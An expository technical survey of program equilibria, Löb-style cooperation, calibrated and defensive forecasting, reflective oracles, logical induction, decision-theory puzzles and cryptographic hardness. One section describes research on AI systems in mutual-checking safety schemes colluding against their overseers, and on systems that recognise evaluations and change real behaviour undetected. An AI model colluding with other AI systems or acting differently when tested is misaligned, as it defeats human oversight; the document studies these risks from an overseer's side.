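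Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, and Glass then repeated them with two other models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of the originals, and Claude Fable 5 matched 78. Fable's safety filter blocked eight rounds because it misclassified a harmless strategy as a cybersecurity threat, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those instead. The agreement is impressive, although 18 of the decisions belong to strategies that always share or always take, which require no interpretation.

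The Mirror strategy shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, the rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking, and following it through more steps never determines which they do. All three judges decided that both Mirrors share.

Glass published the judge's reasoning for a closely related case, in which Mirror met a strategy whose move depends on how copies of its opponent would treat each other. The judge, Opus 4.6, therefore had to decide what two Mirrors would do. It compared them to tit-for-tat players, which cooperate when they meet, and found no reason for them to start by taking. Glass defends this reading on the grounds that someone who writes a reciprocal strategy presumably wants it to cooperate with others like it, but acknowledges that the cooperative choice comes from the judge and not from the strategies.

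Glass calls this circle the Löbian obstacle, although that name normally refers to the separate problem of self-trust.

The experiment doesn't test Löb's theorem, because none of its strategies depends on proofs. Mirror's rule amounts to "I share if and only if you share", which two Mirrors can satisfy by both sharing or both refusing. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots always cooperate. The experiment does show that players can resolve the circular dependence between their choices without a proof if they all accept the same judge and the judge tends to interpret reciprocal rules generously.

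If each player used its own judge, one judge might read a pair of Mirrors as sharing and the other as taking. The Mirror that shared would then get nothing in return. FairBot can't be exploited this way as long as its proof system is sound. In practice, programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem, but without proof they run some risk of being exploited through a random stop or a misreading.

The payoffs also made sharing attractive. Glass assumed that each additional unit of the endowment is worth less than the last, so a dictator who shared gave the recipient about five times the value that the dictator gave up. In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio is two. Mirror finished first, and the always-share and always-take strategies finished last.

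Even so, some strategies that were meant to support cooperation punished each other. Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including those who share with everyone. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from these unconditional sharers. Both refuse to share with exploiters, but they take from each other because they disagree about how to treat unconditional sharers, so reading each other's rules more accurately would not help.

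### Collusion under partial transparency

Overseers of AI systems may not want the systems to cooperate with each other. Some safety schemes have AI systems check each other's work or argue against each other. If each system has an incentive to report the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is then collusion against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues study how much the systems have to know about each other to collude in this way.

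Their experiments use eight simple programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. When the programs can read each other fully, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible in equilibrium. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation.

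They then restricted what the programs know. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers call its caution level. They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove. In one series of experiments, programs were easier to mistake for each other if they behaved alike, and in another if their code looked alike.

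Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. In the behaviour-based experiments with a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 when the information was based on code. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency. Below these thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling.

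The low figures are the most worrying for an overseer, because programs that are not very cautious can collude while knowing little about each other. But the exact thresholds come from eight toy programs, and some of those programs' outcomes depend on how long a proof of a failed search must be, which is unresolved. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs don't fit within the search limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single threshold remained. They expect language models to show a similar effect but have not tested this.

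One theorem by Duclaux and colleagues depends less on the choice of programs. It applies when each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other program observes. A program then cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, because it cannot detect either. As a result, the equilibria in which players don't randomize have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, which in a scheme of mutual checking means that each system reports the other.

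The theorem also applies to tests by outsiders. If a program can distinguish a test from the real interaction, its owner can change its real behaviour without changing its test results. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated. Simulation has the same weakness, because the grounded FairBot learns what its opponent does in the real game only if the opponent cannot tell a simulation from that game.

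The theorem suggests that overseers should limit what AI systems can learn about each other's behaviour. Overseers could still let human auditors inspect code that the other systems can't see, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count inspection by humans among the benefits of open-source games. Such limits on the systems may not be enough if they are copies of one model, because each copy could predict a good deal about the other from its own behaviour, without seeing the other's code.

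## Diagonal arguments used to build forecasters and agents

A program that can look up a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite of what was predicted. Turing's program D defeats any halting checker this way, and the same trick causes problems for weather forecasters, markets that price mathematical sentences, and agents that reason about their own choices.

When an event's probability depends on the forecast, a jump in that probability can make every forecast wrong. Suppose an event happens if and only if the forecast p is below 0.5. Its probability, g(p), is then 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for all others. No forecast satisfies g(p) = p, so every forecast is wrong. If g(p) instead fell continuously from 1 to 0, its graph would cross the line y = p, and the forecast at the crossing would be right.

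Calibrated forecasters, reflective oracles and logical inductors all avoid the jump, then use the crossing point, where g(p) = p, as their forecast, answer or price. They escape the diagonal argument by dropping one of its premises, but they keep this equation, which produces the contradiction in Lawvere's version of Cantor's proof. The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it proves it will not take, keeps the jump and uses the contradiction.

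### A sequence that defeats every deterministic forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which it gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In 1985, Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. A deterministic forecaster's next forecast follows from the outcomes so far, so an adversary who controls the weather can compute it in advance. In Dawid's construction, which *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes as standard, the adversary makes it rain if the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise.

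Take a forecaster that gives a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 1) on day n, where k is the number of rainy days so far:

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | rain |
| 3 | 1 | 2/4 | dry |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 | rain |
| 5 | 2 | 3/6 | dry |
| 6 | 2 | 3/7 | rain |

The pattern continues forever, with no rain on days when the forecast is exactly 50 percent and rain on every day when it is lower. In the long run, the average forecast and the share of rainy days are both close to 50 percent, so you can see the failure only by looking at the two groups of days separately.

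A cleverer rule would not help, because rain follows every forecast below 0.5 and dry weather follows every other forecast. In each of these two groups, the average forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 0.5.

### Hiding the forecast from the adversary

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence if it randomizes. The adversary may know how likely the forecaster is to announce each number, but must choose the weather before learning which number it announces.

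Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide between 49 and 51 percent. Under Dawid's rule, it rains after a forecast of 49 and stays dry after a forecast of 51. An adversary who cannot see the coin cannot follow this rule, so over many days it will rain about equally often after both forecasts. If it rains much more than half the time, the forecaster can raise both numbers.

This escapes the 1985 theorem by dropping the premise that the weather can depend on the announced forecast. The theorem still applies to any forecaster whose coin flips the adversary can see.

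### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues keep the forecaster deterministic and weaken the test. They describe forecasting as a game with a bettor called Skeptic, who trades tickets that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. In each round, Skeptic first announces S(p), the number of tickets it will buy at each possible price p, where a negative number means selling. The forecaster then chooses the forecast p, which sets the ticket price, and the adversary chooses the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Skeptic's money changes by S(p)(y − p).

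If Skeptic gets rich, the forecasts contain a pattern of errors. Vovk and Shafer had earlier turned several laws of probability, such as the law of large numbers, into betting strategies that make Skeptic rich whenever the forecasts violate the law.

The main theorem is that if S is continuous, the forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever gaining:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and Skeptic makes no bet.
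- If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, and Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that are worth at most 1.
- If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic gives tickets away.

A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so these cases cover everything.

On Dawid's sequence, a bettor who buys one ticket when p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gains at least 0.5 in every round. The theorem does not apply to this bettor because its S(p) jumps from 1 to −1 at p = 0.5. If S(p) is continuous and the bettor switches from buying to selling, then at some price in between the bettor does neither, and the forecaster announces that price.

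To be calibrated, the forecaster must pass many such tests at once, each focused on a narrow range of forecasts. Vovk and colleagues point out that its forecasts on Dawid's sequence then approach 0.5. It still rains when the forecast is just below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, but an observer who can read forecasts only to finite precision cannot detect this.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, present the method as a way of correcting past mistakes. Suppose that the only goal is for the average forecast to match the average outcome. Let R be the sum of the errors y − p so far. After one more round, the square of the sum is

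R² + 2(y − p)R + (y − p)².

If R is positive, a forecast of 1 makes the middle term zero or negative, and if R is negative, a forecast of 0 does the same. The square therefore grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds the average error is at most 1/√T.

For calibration, the forecaster weights each past error by how close the past forecast was to the candidate p. It then searches for a p at which the sum of the weighted errors is zero, halving the range at each step. Under any test that changes gradually with the forecast, the average error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

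Perdomo and Recht trace this calculation to Andrey Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of a law of large numbers. Kolmogorov also expanded a square, but his middle terms average to zero because of how chance works, while the defensive forecaster gets a similar effect by choosing its forecasts. Defensive forecasting therefore reuses the proof of a positive theorem. Dawid's impossibility argument contributes the adversary and shows which tests are too sharp to pass.

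A small amount of randomness is enough to pass the sharp tests too. Perdomo and Recht randomly round each defensive forecast to a neighbouring point on a grid, with the nearer point more likely. With steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. (Their printed example swaps these probabilities, but their proof requires the ones given here.) The chance of announcing any particular number then changes gradually with the underlying forecast, even though the announced number still jumps. On Dawid's sequence, forecasts slightly above and slightly below 0.5 nearly all round to 0.5, and it rains on about half of those days.

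### What calibration leaves out

When the only goal is for the average forecast to match the average outcome, the defensive forecaster predicts that each outcome will repeat the last one. On Dawid's sequence, it forecasts 0 and the outcome is 1, then it forecasts 1 and the outcome is 0, and so on. Every forecast is completely certain and wrong, but the two averages are almost equal.

Perdomo and Recht give an even odder example, in which the task is to output a number that the outcome will fall below in 90 percent of rounds. The method meets this target without using any data, by outputting the highest possible value in nine rounds out of ten and the lowest in the remaining one.

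Full calibration is harder to satisfy trivially, but it still does not make forecasts informative. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is calibrated if it rains on half the days, even if looking at the sky each morning would have shown whether it would rain. Vovk and colleagues can make their tests depend on such observations. Even a version without observations adapted fairly quickly to both changes in a sequence of 1,000 random bits, 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, although its forecasts stayed around 0.5 for a time while rising toward 1.

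### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs that predict each other. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and it may give answers that no computer could work out. The oracle in this paper answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. M can itself consult the oracle, including about its own output.

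Let M be the program that queries the oracle on whether M will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is greater than 0.5, M returns 1 with probability less than 0.5. The oracle should then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is less than 0.5, M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5. The oracle should then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
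- If q is exactly 0.5, M returns 1 with probability 0.5. The oracle may then answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

The oracle therefore has to answer yes with probability 0.5. If M's query used a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle would, by the same reasoning, have to answer yes with probability 0.7, so M would return 1 exactly 30 percent of the time.

Even if M queried the oracle a thousand times with the same question and returned the opposite of the majority answer, some value of q would still work. M's chance of returning 1 would fall much more steeply as q rises, but still continuously.

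### The role of Kakutani's theorem

The oracle has to be right about all programs at once, including programs that ask about each other. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues consider two infinite lists. One gives the probability of a yes to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program returns 1. They then define an update of both lists:

1. The new answers are those that the old program probabilities require.
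2. The new probability for a program comes from running it for one step and looking up what the old lists give for the result. If the step is a question to the oracle, the new probability is an average over the two possible answers.

If an update can leave both lists unchanged, the answers agree with what the programs do, so the lists describe a reflective oracle.

The best-known fixed-point theorem, by L. E. J. Brouwer, does not apply because it requires a continuous update, and here the required answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability passes p. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers updates that permit a set of results for each input. Each set must be non-empty and contain everything between any two of its members. If a sequence of inputs and permitted results approaches a limit, the limiting result must also be permitted for the limiting input.

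Letting the oracle answer at random meets these conditions. When a program's probability equals p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability from 0 to 1, which fills the jump in the graph with a vertical line. If it had to give a definite yes or no, the set of allowed probabilities would contain only 0 and 1. Because there are infinitely many programs, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

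Randomness avoids the contradiction here too, since Turing's argument assumes a checker that gives definite answers. The oracle still handles M, the program that refers to itself and reverses the prediction about it. Its answer for M solves the equation that had no solution when answers were definite.

### From oracles to games

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Suppose their expected utilities are u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

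The agent doesn't have to simulate its environment, so the environment can contain other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other, one of them would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads with probability one half.

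This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. In a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

These agents know the game and share an oracle that already reflects what everyone will do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who instead have to learn about each other. In 1993 they showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other in a repeated game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large class of strategies that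 also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

Small classes of strategies are easy to find. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until another player defects, and then defect. But the class of all computable strategies fails, because a computable player cannot learn to predict every computable opponent. The proof is a diagonal argument in which one of those opponents runs the player's program and does the opposite of the predicted move.

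*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. A 2016 conference version covered players who do not know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues say that this version did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and that the new paper does.

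In a known repeated game, the Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the game is unknown, they use Thompson sampling: each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1.

These strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right answer. This makes the result much more concrete than an imaginary oracle, but the program cannot determine how close each approximation is to the right answer.

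### Logical induction

A reasoner with limited time has to form beliefs about mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent. Each day, a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list, and the reasoner sets new prices.

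A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning the program's running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. The trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general existence theorem, which states that for any process that lists theorems, there is a computable sequence of beliefs that no such trader can exploit.

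The diagonal argument against such a market uses a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders should buy. Otherwise χ is false and they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents profits at any price.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which amounts to letting traders see prices only with finite precision. This is the same solution that Vovk and colleagues use, and here too it ensures that there are prices at which the trader can't profit.

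To find such prices for one trader, we define an adjustment that takes any list of prices and adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences are true. When there is only one sentence, this is the defensive forecaster's rule.

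A program that searches through lists of fractions can get close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total. To handle infinitely many traders, the algorithm caps how much each can lose and combines them into one, with weights small enough to keep the total finite. If any of them could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, which is impossible because its gains never exceed $1.

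Each day, a new sentence χ states that its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price stayed at 30 cents, every χ would be true, and a trader could gain 70 cents per share by buying. If it stayed at 70 cents, every χ would be false, and a trader could gain 70 cents per share by selling. The price must therefore approach 50 cents. If χ used 80 cents as its threshold instead, the price would approach 80 cents.

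On any given day, the price is still either slightly below 50 cents or not, so χ is either true or false. Anyone can find out which later by computing that day's price. But on the day itself, a continuous trader can't react sharply enough to a tiny price difference to profit from it.

A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while an agent that requires proof faces the Löbian obstacle to such trust. Levine suggests using logical induction to judge an unfamiliar opponent before there is a proof of what it will do, which FairBot cannot do.

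But the guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues note that you could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor. They call their algorithm impractical, so for now it is mainly evidence that limited reasoners can have sensible beliefs about themselves.

### The $5 and $10 problem

An agent that compares its options by proving what each would lead to can talk itself into a bad choice. Suppose it can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its payoff U is the value of the note it takes. It knows its own code and the rule for U. It looks for a proof in PA of a sentence of this form, with x greater than y:

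"If I take $5, then U = x, and if I take $10, then U = y."

If the agent finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent does in fact take the $5, even though this rule looks sensible because $5 is never the better choice here. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. If PA proves P, the agent takes the $5, so U = 5 and the first half of P is true.
2. The agent then does not take the $10. The second half of P is therefore also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
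3. PA can verify both steps from the code, so it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Such a proof is spurious. Every step is valid and P is true, but P doesn't show what the agent would have got for taking the $10. P is true because the agent acts on the proof, just as FairBot cooperates because it acts on a proof.

### The chicken rule

To fix this, the agent first searches for proofs about its own actions. If it finds a proof in PA that it will not take the $10, it takes the $10. Otherwise, if it finds a proof that it will not take the $5, it takes the $5. It compares payoffs only if it finds neither proof.

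PA can prove from the rule for U that if the agent takes the $10, then U = 10. According to P, if the agent takes the $10, then U = 0. A proof of P would therefore give a proof that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would respond by taking the $10, which would make P false.

So PA proves that if P is provable, P is false. If PA also proved P, it would prove that P is provable, and so that P is false. A consistent system can't prove both P and its negation, so the spurious proof doesn't exist. Any other sentence that favours the $5 also conflicts with the rule for U, so a proof of it would yield a proof that the agent will not take a particular note. The agent would respond by taking that note, and PA would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent takes the $10.

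The agent takes any action that PA proves it will not take, just as Turing's program D does the opposite of what the halting checker predicts. The diagonal argument shows that PA, if it is sound, cannot prove that the agent will avoid any particular action. The designer wants this limit, so the design reuses the argument without trying to escape its conclusion.

### The limits of the rule

PA cannot prove that the agent takes the $10 either, because this would also prove that the agent does not take the $5, and the agent would then take the $5. PA+1 adds the assumption that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove that the agent takes the $10 because it does not rule out that PA proves its own inconsistency. If PA did, it would also prove that the agent finds a proof against taking the $10 and therefore takes it. This would prove that the agent does not take the $5, so the agent would take the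 $5. A system that also assumes that PA+1 is consistent rules out this case and can prove that the agent takes the $10. Predicting the agent therefore requires a stronger system than the agent's own.

This makes it difficult for such an agent to cooperate with others. If the agent had to choose between cooperating and defecting, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA would never find one that the agent cooperates, so the FairBot would always defect. An overseer who reasons in PA also could not prove that the agent will avoid a harmful action to which the rule applies. If the agent's own proof system were inconsistent, it would contain a proof that the agent will not take the first action it checks, and the agent would then take that action, however harmful.

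An agent that has to finish must also limit the length of the proofs it searches for. PA can then prove which note the agent takes by working through the whole computation, but this proof is too long for the agent to find. Spurious proofs also exist, and the rule only prevents the agent from finding them. The search for proofs about the agent's own action must allow slightly longer proofs than the comparison of payoffs does, because deriving "I will not take the $10" from a spurious proof takes a few extra lines.

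The rule also applies only to proofs. An agent that reasons with probabilities could be almost certain that it will not take the $10 and have very poor estimates of what would happen if it did. A common substitute is to have the agent try every action occasionally, which is a problem if some actions are dangerous.

Even with unlimited searches and a consistent system, the chicken rule does not make every comparison sensible. In the Troll Bridge puzzle, an agent that follows the rule gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. But if it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

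Suppose PA proves "if I cross, I get −10". The agent would then cross only if PA also proved that crossing has a higher payoff than staying, or that the agent will not cross. In both cases PA would prove that the agent does not cross. If the agent did cross, PA could prove that too, so PA would be inconsistent and the troll would destroy the bridge. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the sentence itself. The agent therefore stays, although the bridge is safe as long as PA is consistent.

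## Computational hardness as the basis of cryptography

Löb's theorem and Turing's halting argument apply even to a reasoner with unlimited time. Cryptography instead relies on tasks that can be finished eventually, but not soon enough to help an attacker. An eavesdropper may have all the information needed to work out a secret key, so only the amount of computation required protects it. The people who chose the key can skip that computation because they knew the key from the start.

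### Agreeing on a secret in public

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a key in advance, for example by courier. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

Their method uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Everyone knows p and another number, g. Suppose p = 23 and g = 5:

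1. Alice chooses the secret number 6 and publishes 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
2. Bob chooses the secret number 15 and publishes 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
3. Alice raises Bob's number to the power of her secret, and gets 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's number to the power of his secret, and gets 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both have computed 5⁹⁰ mod 23, since 6 × 15 = 90, and the result, 2, is their shared key. The eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way to get the key is to find the exponent x for which 5ˣ mod 23 = 8, which is the discrete logarithm of 8.

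Powers are quick to compute because squaring doubles the exponent. Bob squares 5 three times to get 5², 5⁴ and 5⁸, then multiplies these together with 5 to get 5¹⁵. With a prime of b bits, each power takes at most 2b multiplications. Finding the exponent from the remainder is harder because the remainders rise and fall irregularly. The first six powers of 5 are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so a remainder close to the target gives no hint about which exponent to try next.

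An eavesdropper can still do better than trying every power. She can make a table of 5⁰ to 5⁴, which are 1, 5, 2, 10 and 4, and then divide 8 by 5⁵ until she gets a number in the table. The first division gives 5, which is 5¹, so Alice's secret is 5 + 1 = 6. For a prime of b bits, this method takes about 2^(b/2) operations, which was also Diffie and Hellman's estimate for the best attack on a well-chosen prime:

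| Length of p | User's multiplications | Attacker's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 200 | 10¹⁵ |
| 200 bits | 400 | 10³⁰ |
| 400 bits | 800 | 10⁶⁰ |

Doubling the length of the prime doubles the number of multiplications for the user and makes each one slower, but it squares the number of operations for the attacker. These estimates date from 1976, and mathematicians have since found much faster attacks. Systems that use this scheme now need primes of at least 2,048 bits.

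Alice also can't tell from the exchange whose number she has received. Diffie and Hellman therefore proposed that users publish their numbers in a directory that outsiders could read but not alter.

### A conjectured impossibility

Nobody has proved that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Diffie and Hellman wrote that they "assume" the best known algorithm is close to optimal. They also could not prove that an eavesdropper needs to compute discrete logarithms, since there might be another way to get the key from 8 and 19.

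Every problem that public-key cryptography relies on is only conjectured to be impossible to solve quickly, and the main evidence is that many capable people have failed to find a fast algorithm. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Twenty years of research had produced no fast method for discrete logarithms or for factoring large numbers, but it had greatly improved the slow ones, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

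Key exchange relies on an unproven conjecture, rather than on a step from a proof as FairBot does, so it stops working if the conjecture is false. Most theorems in cryptography are reductions, which are procedures that would turn any successful attack on a system into a fast algorithm for a problem that people believe is hard. A reduction is valid whether or not the problem is hard, so it can be reused even where no hardness exists.

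### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

If P = NP, this kind of cryptography would be impossible. Anyone who guesses a key can quickly check it, and P = NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is quick to solve.

P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances of some problems are hard. Diffie and Hellman saw this limitation in the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. A fast method for every instance would prove P = NP, yet many instances are easy. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, writing the total in binary gives the answer. A list of 100 random 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, but their totals are at most 39 bits long, so a huge number of subsets share each total, and about 2³⁸ guesses are enough to find one that matches.

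Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, any of which could be ours. He illustrates them with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who, according to legend, answered quickly when his teacher told the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution Grouse can present to the class afterwards.

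| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | Spend a week finding a problem that takes Gauss more than a day |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | Defeat Gauss with a problem that he cannot solve either |
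| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Defeat Gauss and then present the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree with another pupil, aloud in class, on a problem that only the two of them can answer |

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, creating a problem would take legitimate users about as much work as solving it would take an attacker, and attackers are usually willing to work much harder than users. Pessiland has plenty of hard problems, but legitimate users can't solve them either, so these problems give them no advantage over an eavesdropper.

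### What a one-way function adds

A function f is one-way if it is fast to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. An attacker is given f(x) for a random n-bit x and succeeds by finding any input with the same output. For every fast randomized attack and every constant c, the probability of success must be below 1/n^c for all sufficiently large n. A function that always returns 0 hides x completely but is not one-way, because any input gives the right output.

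A one-way function f provides hard problems with known answers, because finding an input that produces f(x) is hard, but the person who chose x already knows one. Impagliazzo shows that any method of generating such problems yields a one-way function. Suppose a program uses random bits to generate a hard problem together with its solution. Consider the function that takes those bits and returns only the problem. Anyone who could invert it could recover suitable bits from the problem, rerun the program and get the solution. Since the problem is hard, the function must be one-way.

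Diffie and Hellman describe how a computer can check passwords without storing them. It stores f(password), where f is a one-way function, then applies f to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals the stored list still has to invert f to recover the passwords.

Digital signatures work in a similar way. In a scheme that Diffie and Hellman credit to Leslie Lamport, Alice prepares to sign one bit by choosing two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and publishing f(x₀) and f(x₁). She later reveals x₀ to sign a 0, or x₁ to sign a 1. Anyone can check the number she reveals, but only she could have produced it. Each pair can be used to sign only one bit.

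One-way functions are also enough for encryption between people who already share a key but, as far as anyone knows, not for two strangers to agree on a key. This is why Impagliazzo separates Minicrypt from Cryptomania.

### One problem that decides whether one-way functions exist

Factoring and discrete logarithms are only two candidates, and either could turn out to be easy even if one-way functions exist. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) found a natural problem whose difficulty determines whether one-way functions exist. The problem is to compute Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within time t, where t is polynomial in the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

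Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every fast randomized algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε > 0 is any constant.

The one-way function built from the hardness of computing Kᵗ takes a length ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then returns ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting it means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given string. Anyone who could do this could compute Kᵗ by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, … until the inversion succeeds.

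An attack on the function might work only on its typical outputs, while Kᵗ has to be hard on uniformly random strings. However, every string has a program at most a constant number of bits longer than the string itself, so a random program prints each string often enough that no string is rarer among the outputs than among random strings by more than a factor proportional to n. If the attack fails rarely enough on the outputs, it therefore also fails rarely on random strings. This argument gives a function on which every attack fails at least a small share of the time, and a standard technique turns that function into a fully one-way function.

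The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Their outputs have short programs, consisting of the generator and the seed, while random strings almost never do. A fast algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

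An algorithm that makes occasional mistakes might make them on the generator's outputs, which could be a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are too numerous and too evenly spread for the algorithm's errors to cover them.

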